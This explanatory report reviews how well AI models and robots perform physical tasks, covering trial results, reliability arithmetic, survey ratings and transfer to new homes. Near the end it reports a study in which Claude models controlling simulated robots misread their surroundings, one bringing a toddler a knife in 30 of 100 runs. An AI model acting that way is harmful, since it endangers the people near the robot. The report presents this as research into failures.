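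| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block and put it down | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | None |
| Grasp a mango next to a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Gripper tried to close across the mango's long side, or hit the peach |
| Insert a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Wrist reached its limit, or the block was misaligned |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Gripper reached for objects inside the cup |
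| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Arm knocked over the shelf |
| Overall | 40% | 80% | |

Zhou and colleagues interpret the failures as a gap between understanding a task and carrying it out. That fits the misaligned block but not the pouring task. The objects in the cup were out of the gripper's reach, and the model sometimes kept trying to grab them instead of tipping the cup. It had chosen the wrong method, and one demonstration fixed this. In one trial, the model poured out two objects at once, which the demonstration had not shown.

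The mango is harder to classify. It was longer than the gripper's maximum opening, so the gripper had to turn and close across the shorter side, approaching at an angle to avoid the peach. This would be obvious to a person. The model has certainly seen many descriptions of mangoes, but it still had to combine the fruit's measured shape, the gripper's width and the peach's position into one movement. The demonstration helped in some trials, so at least part of the problem was choosing the movement rather than making it.

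Other tests on real robots also give mixed results. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes trials by Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, in which a two-armed robot had to select the right object. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of trials when it chose its own movements, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. When it could only pick from a list of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of trials on an easier version of the test. So ready-made commands don't always help, even though they handle much of the physical work.

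On the hardest tasks of a real-robot version of RoboDojo, the best language model finishes about one in ten, according to Playground. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees, because those totals include about nine failures for every success. If the model succeeded nine times in ten at the same speed and price, each completed task would take about 3 minutes and $12. Playground projects that success rate within a year if progress continues at its autumn pace, but only about one success in four at the slower pace of the past two years.

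Size is an obstacle to using such a model in a robot, as are cost and speed. One researcher quoted by Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* points out that GPT-6 Astra is far too large to run on board, so a robot would need a smaller backup in case its internet connection failed. Astra's abilities have shocked roboticists, but the Yale doctoral student Haoxiang You says in the same article that "currently it's not very useful".

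### Ten failures in a thousand

In the laboratory, a success rate of 80% or 90% is often considered good. Over 1,000 picks in a warehouse, a 99% success rate means ten failures, and 99.9% means one. How serious those failures are depends on who has to deal with them.

Suppose a robot makes 600 picks an hour, the top rate of the bin-picking robot in *Pickalo*, and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure.

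| Success rate | Failures in 1,000 picks | Human help per robot, each hour | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 99% | 10 | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1.2 minutes | 50 |

A warehouse robot that succeeds on 95% of its picks needs a full-time helper, who could do the picking instead. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% lets one person supervise ten times as many robots, but to get there engineers must eliminate nine out of ten of the remaining failures, many of which come from situations that seldom appear in the training data.

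Short tests can't measure reliability of this kind. If a robot succeeds n times in a row, the lowest true success rate that would still produce such a streak at least 5% of the time is

0.05^(1/n).

GPT-6 Astra moved a block successfully in five out of five attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. Showing that a robot succeeds 99% of the time takes about 300 consecutive successes, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. Hardly any of the experiments described so far included that many trials on a real robot.

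The required success rate also depends on how much harm one failure does. Dyna Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Somebody can refold the 2,000 or so that failed, but a cooking robot can't undo burning the onions.

### What robots can be trusted to do

Rivière and Denain rated robots on specific jobs in their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, a research institute. They looked for reliability, speed and transfer (success with objects, places or tasks outside the training data).

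| Job | Reliability | Speed compared with a person | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver food | High, though wheeled robots occasionally get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones in a few cities |
| Pick items in a warehouse | Above 99%, possibly 99.9% | Similar or faster | Thousands of items, in places arranged for the robot |
| Sort packages on a belt | About 95% over an hour | 4 times slower | Not shown |
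| Insert small objects | 83% for threading shoelaces, often unmeasured elsewhere | Usually 3–5 times slower | Not shown |
| Assemble furniture | No robot has done the whole job | Not measured | Not shown |
| Fold clothes | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for jeans | 5 to 10 times slower, or worse | 50 new items in a new home |
| Clean a kitchen | Parts of the job only | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | Some parts, in a few new homes |

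The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, and many of the other figures come from companies describing their own robots. The robot that came closest to building furniture positioned planks for a shelf while a person drove in the screws.

Physical Intelligence's attempt at Holson's 15 household challenges is an example from the middle of this range. Holson arranged the challenges in five events, each with a gold, silver and bronze task. The company's robots did the gold task in three events, including going through a self-closing door and washing a greasy pan, and the silver task in the other two. The robot needed a metal tool to peel an orange, which broke the rules, so the company didn't count that task.

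The robots' 52% success rate doesn't count partial successes. Physical Intelligence reports that the robots got 72% of the way through the tasks on average, so failed attempts often made some progress. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. But these were demonstrations of what the robots could learn, and a robot that succeeds about half the time is no use as a warehouse helper like those in the table above.

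Later results fit the same broad order, with some surprises. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid. All nine walked it to the goal in every navigation episode, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra also fitted a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor in all ten episodes, which is more precise work than handling laundry. The difficulty of a task for a robot evidently depends on more than precision, since cloth bends into shapes that are hard to predict, while a rigid part keeps its shape.

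Results from commercial trials of housework are more encouraging. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot that ran without human control 92% of the time, and another robot that packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Both figures originally come from the company. If no two laundry robots needed help at the same time, one person could cover about 12 of them.

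*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. This doesn't conflict with the earlier figure, which measures the share of working time on a job that the company chose because its robot could nearly do it. The 88% figure covers a range of tasks, most of which nobody would yet put a robot to work on.

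### Changing the surroundings

Companies usually reach 99% by making the job easier. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows thousands of kinds of items, works in an area closed to people, barely moves from its spot, and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to move it into position first. Robots that carry goods between the floors of a building may signal the lift electronically so they don't have to find and press a button. Even the shelf-building robot was given a final plank with handles made for its gripper.

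Each of these changes reduces what the robot has to perceive or makes its movements less demanding. A robot in an area without people doesn't have to avoid them, and a handle in a known place makes a difficult grasp easy. Companies' willingness to pay for these changes is indirect evidence that perception and movement limit robots, because none of the changes would help a robot whose main problem was deciding what to do.

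Homes are much harder to change. People won't replace their pots or rearrange their furniture to suit a robot, and the scene is different every evening. But household customers can be patient, because a robot that folds laundry five times slower than a person still saves its owner time. For this reason, Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do about three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, but mostly in limited settings, and that they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, notes that packing is among the easiest jobs to automate, with robots able to do 97% of its tasks. In welding, a robot with a camera can make the weld, but the welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result,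 and automating all of that costs about five times as much as human labour.

A robot can do the central movement of a job well and still not be worth buying. Anthropic extrapolates from past robot prices that the competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. That forecast could easily be wrong if one general-purpose robot can also do the surrounding work, because the buyer would no longer need a separate machine for each part of the job.

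### Failing in a new home

Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer. Most of the impressive robots have practised one task in one setting, and nobody has shown that they can do it elsewhere. In Physical Intelligence's key demonstrations, for instance, the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

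Poor transfer to new settings is compatible with the claim that perception and movement are the limit, because it describes where a robot fails and leaves the cause open. Suppose a robot loads the dishwasher perfectly in its training kitchen and fails in someone's home. The door might be stiffer than any it has practised on, which is a movement problem. The depth camera might misread a glossy black rack, or the robot might not recognise that the plates in the rack are already clean. To find the cause, an engineer could let a person operate the robot, supply the exact positions of the rack and dishes, or add a sentence to the instruction.

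In Project Fetch, the team with Claude trained a detector to recognise a green ball, and it worked in tests. But when somebody put the ball on the green artificial grass where the robot was supposed to bring it, the robot couldn't find it at first. The robot's legs and plan hadn't changed, so this was a small failure of perception, caused by the human team's choice of what to teach the detector.

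In other cases, the robot's controller fails to recognise the situation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then as simulated scenes in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. In the simulations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the smallest model named in the paper's summary, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Since the models behave well when a text spells out the situation, they presumably know that toddlers shouldn't have knives. They had more trouble recognising such a situation from the robot's view, a problem that lies somewhere between perception and understanding. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

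If a trained policy closes the gripper beside an unfamiliar cup, it may be unclear whether perception or motor control failed, because the policy may have no separate estimate of the cup's position to check.

General-purpose models can help test how much poor transfer explains robots' failures, because they are trained on much broader data than a policy trained in one kitchen. Across 164 simulated tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at tasks requiring adaptation to new objects or scenes and 36% of attempts at tasks requiring precision. This suggests that a model can adapt to change and still be limited by its motor control. However, some of the gap comes from the mix of benchmarks. On RoboTwin 2.0 alone, the rates were nearly equal, at 76.0% for adaptation and 77.5% for precision.

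Rivière and Denain's own evidence on navigation supports the claim about perception and movement. They say navigation succeeds because a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off and doesn't have to manage contact forces. Autonomous vehicles work in mines, under water and even on Mars, so unfamiliar surroundings alone can't be what stops household robots. Anthropic's index also supports this, finding that robots can do little of the work of nurses and general repairers even in highly controlled environments, where they wouldn't need to adapt to a new place.

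Transfer better explains why picking works more than 99% of the time in a warehouse while similar grasps fail in a home. The best evidence on how much transfer matters comes from bedroom tidying. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes and tested it in homes it had never seen. It did nearly as well as a version trained directly in the test homes, yet it often failed on its first try. Varied training data had closed most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar homes, so the remaining failures would probably have happened in a familiar bedroom too.
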